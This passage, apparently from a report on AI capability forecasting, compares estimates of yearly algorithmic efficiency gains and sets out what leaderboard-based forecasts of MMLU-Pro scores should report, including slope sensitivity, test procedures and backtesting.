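| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models | 2.1-fold | not given |
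| Epoch AI | Judgement based on several studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80 per cent) |

The first interval is probably too narrow, since a recalculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5 and 64. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold a year without using a scaling slope, by taking the fall in the price of reaching a given score with open models and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. This estimate is based on the cost of running models rather than training them, so it supports the lower estimates only indirectly.

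Forecasters often multiply estimates of yearly efficiency growth by the growth of compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites 4-fold growth in training compute and the 6-fold efficiency estimate, and settles on a conservative 10-fold yearly growth in "effective compute". With Epoch AI's interval for efficiency, 4-fold growth in compute would put the growth of effective compute anywhere from 8-fold to 200-fold. The efficiency estimate also depends on the analyst's slope for compute. A slope that is too steep overstates the gains from compute and makes the efficiency estimate too low. These errors partly cancel in a forecast, but only while compute keeps growing at the same rate as before.

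### What a forecast should report

Anyone forecasting from leaderboard data should first state their assumptions about recipes. Suppose a developer's typical model has a normalised MMLU-Pro score of 50 per cent, and the developer plans one with ten times the compute. The main slope from Mertens and colleagues predicts 69 per cent if methods stay the same. If the new model uses methods from 20 months later, adding their period effect raises the prediction to 81 per cent. Both forecasts are reasonable, but only the first describes the effect of compute alone.

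The forecast should also show how much it depends on the slope. Using a slope of 0.467 or 1.096 instead of 0.789 changes the forecast from 69 per cent to 61 or 75 per cent. For a single model, the variation between models with similar compute matters even more. The gap of 1.27 in log-odds between efficient and inefficient models from major developers implies a range of roughly 54 to 81 per cent for the middle 80 per cent of models, if the gap is symmetrical around the forecast. A forecast of the average over many models can use a narrower range.

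Readers also need the pooled and within-family slopes side by side, with the number of separate pretraining runs behind each. The estimate of 6-fold yearly progress, for example, takes its slope from only 12 Llama models. If the two slopes differ, the forecaster should explain which one suits the question. Even if they match, the forecaster should list any known differences in training text, distillation or post-training within each family.

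A forecast should also specify the test procedure. Zhang and colleagues put the MMLU-Pro boundary at 56 per cent for 10^24 operations. The Qwen Team reports 69.6 per cent for its updated 4-billion-parameter chat model, which was pretrained with slightly less compute. The Qwen Team used its own test procedure, so the higher score does not prove the boundary wrong. However, a forecaster who mixed the two sources could easily mistake a difference in testing for progress.

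The forecaster should test the method on models released after the ones it was fitted to, and report whether the errors were mostly too high or too low. The test should include models that exceed the largest compute in the fitted data by about the same factor as the real forecast does. It helps to decide in advance what result would show that the old relation between size and recipe no longer holds. For a boundary meant to sit above 98 per cent of models, that result could be more than 4 per cent of new models scoring above it in two successive quarters.
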